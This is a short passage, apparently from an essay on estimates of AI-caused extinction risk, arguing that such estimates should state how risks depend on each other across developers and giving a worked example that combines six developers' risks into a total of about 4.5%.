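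None of the four estimates in the table comes with a stated dependence. This omission is harmless while each estimate is used as a single figure for the world, but it matters once somebody divides that figure among developers or adds up figures for several developers.

A complete statement can be short. An author might write that each of six developers has a 2% chance of causing human extinction with its own models by the end of 2030, and that 1.5 percentage points of this come from a flaw they would all share. If the remaining risks are independent, a reader can work out that the total is about 4.5%.
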